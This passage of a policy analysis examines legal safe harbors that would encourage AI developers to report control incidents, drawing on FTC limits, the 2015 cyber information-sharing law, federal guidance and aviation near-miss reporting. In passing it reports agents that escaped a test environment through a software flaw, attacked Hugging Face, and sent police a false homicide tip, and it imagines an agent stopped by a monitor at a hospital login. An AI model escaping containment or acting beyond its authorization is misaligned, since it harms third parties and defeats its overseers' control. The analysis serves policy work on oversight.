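But an agency cannot cancel other people's claims. Whatever the FTC promises, California can continue its suit against OpenAI, and Hugging Face could still sue for its losses. Federal prosecutors could still act unless the Justice Department made a similar promise, and a later administration could withdraw either promise. An agency also cannot stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy of a report.

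The 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies keeps reports filed under it out of evidence in court, but victims can still prove the same facts from other records. Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers. Reporting would then not worsen a company's legal position, but the company would still owe damages for the harm.

The value of a safe harbor also depends on how serious a legal threat it removes. Federal prosecutors would struggle to bring a hacking charge over something an AI system did without instructions, and the FTC can seldom fine a company for a first violation. The safe harbor would mainly protect a developer from an FTC order, which could require outside assessments for 20 years. The developer's largest legal risks would still come from states and private plaintiffs.

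### The 2015 information-sharing law

The White House issued the memo partly in case Congress failed to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government. An indicator might be the internet address an attack comes from or a description of the flaw it exploits, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks the attack. The law protects companies that follow its procedures from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over monitoring for threats and sharing this information. Reuters notes that some of that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

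The law does not excuse the security failure behind an incident. If a hospital shares the address of a hacker who stole its patients' records, the patients cannot sue it for sharing the address, but they can sue it for leaving the records unprotected. Similarly, if OpenAI shared the software flaw its agents used to leave their test environment, the law could protect it from lawsuits over the disclosure, but not from lawsuits over how it chose to run the test.

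Much of what the government wants to know about an AI agent, such as how the developer trained it, may not be a threat indicator. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing (a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others) from incident reporting (a formal notice to an authority). The 2015 law was written for information sharing, but the task force demanded something closer to incident reporting in its October warning.

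The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expires on December 11 under a measure that Trump approved on September 2 (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears*). Stan writes that the law's protections lapsed in January, but under the September measure they were in force when the White House issued its memo. Thirty-five industry groups had asked Congress to extend them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Banks, utilities and others want them to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the law expires, the memo cannot replace its protection from private lawsuits, because only a statute can provide that.

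### The reporting process and the voluntary guidance

By mid-November Michael was still working on the reporting standards for developers, and the task force had not adopted any rule. EconoTimes reports that the task force has three subcommittees, one for working with infrastructure operators, one for incident reporting and response, and one for law enforcement. A developer's lawyers will want to know whether the law enforcement subcommittee will see what the developer reports to the incident subcommittee.

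In the meantime, developers have voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The reporting practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

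The guidance defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed act that gets around the operator's safeguards. This definition is much broader than those in the state laws. The safeguards can be implicit, the incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A developer that followed the guidance would therefore report many incidents that no law requires it to.

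NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into a company's computers causes both. But the agencies list unauthorized communication with outsiders and unauthorized financial transactions as control incidents that may not involve cybersecurity. The false homicide tip was an unauthorized communication with outsiders, so the December memo, which focuses on cybersecurity, probably would not cover it.

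The guidance also covers near-misses, which stop just short of a control incident. Suppose an agent finds a working password for a hospital's booking system, but a monitor stops it from logging in. Nobody can sue, because nobody was harmed. But if another agent gets in six months later, the hospital's lawyers could use the developer's report of the first attempt to show that it had been warned. Companies may therefore be especially reluctant to report near-misses, even though they can learn from them without anyone being harmed.

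The agencies deferred developing a scale for scoring incident severity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, also lists evidence collection and information sharing as areas that need more work.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI would make much more reporting mandatory by extending existing state and European laws to near-misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Officials would check that developers had made the fixes. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company responsible for it.

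GovAI also recommends pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. The White House memo offers protection in return for voluntary reports, whereas GovAI would protect companies but also require them to report. GovAI's approach seems better, because a company with something embarrassing to hide is the least likely to report voluntarily.

### How aviation protects people who report close calls

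On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license as long as:

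- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years

A separate FAA program covers airlines. An airline that discovers it has missed an inspection can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA immediately, before the agency finds out, and then fixes the problem to the agency's satisfaction. Neither program stops passengers from suing after a crash.

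The most striking evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. A 2001 law there promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for incidents they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished failure to report, so protection may explain only part of the increase.

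An outside body without enforcement powers could collect AI developers' reports, as NASA does for aviation. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and the details of an incident may reveal which one was responsible. If accidents were excluded, as they are in aviation, a developer could get protection for an agent that a monitor stopped at the hospital's login page, but not for the attack on Hugging Face.

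### Whether protection is worth its price

A developer that considers only money will report an incident nobody else knows about if

R < q × (H + C),

where R is the cost of reporting, q is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, H is what the company would then owe for the incident, and C is any extra penalty for hiding it. Suppose an incident would lead to $6 million in private and state claims and $4 million in federal penalties, and there is a 20% chance that it comes out anyway.

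| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty for hiding | $10 million | $2 million | Hide |
| Federal safe harbor | $6 million | $2 million | Hide |
| $25 million penalty for hiding | $10 million | $7 million | Hide |
| Safe harbor and penalty for hiding | $6 million | $7 million | Report |

In this example, neither the safe harbor nor the penalty is enough alone. Better tracing could replace the penalty. If the chance of discovery rose to 70%, hiding an incident would cost $7 million on average even without a penalty, so a developer with a safe harbor would report it.

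The objection to protection is that the administration declined to back advance rules on the grounds that liability would keep developers careful, and it is now asking agencies to impose less liability. A developer that expects to pay $6 million for an incident instead of $10 million has less reason to prevent it. The objection is strong when the developer would have reported anyway, but weaker when it would have stayed silent. In the table, a company that hides the incident expects to pay $2 million, while one that reports it under the combined policy pays $6 million. A company that the policy persuades to report therefore has more reason to prevent the incident.

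The administration has so far offered only part of that policy. It has asked agencies to ease liability, but no federal statute penalizes a developer for failing to report an uninstructed act. The October warning was meant to serve as the threat, but it carried no penalty.

### The two months in Philadelphia

Fear of liability explains little of the two-month delay in reporting the false homicide tip, because for most of that time Anthropic did not know that its model had sent the tip. It could account for at most the last week or two, between the discovery and the call to the police, and checking the facts would also have taken some of that time. Anthropic reported the incident without a safe harbor, which suggests that companies do not always need such protection to report incidents.

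Better monitoring would therefore have helped the police more than a promise of protection. The federal guidance recommends watching for unexpected activity and, where possible, limiting agents to a list of approved sites. Such a list could have kept the model off the police website.

A safe harbor could encourage that monitoring if it copied the FAA's rule of counting the reporting deadline from when the pilot should have known about the violation. A developer that overlooked an obvious entry in its logs for two months would lose its protection, so it would have a reason to check them sooner. However, a company that had already missed the deadline would gain nothing by coming forward. If the protection instead shrank with each week of delay, the company would still have some reason to report.
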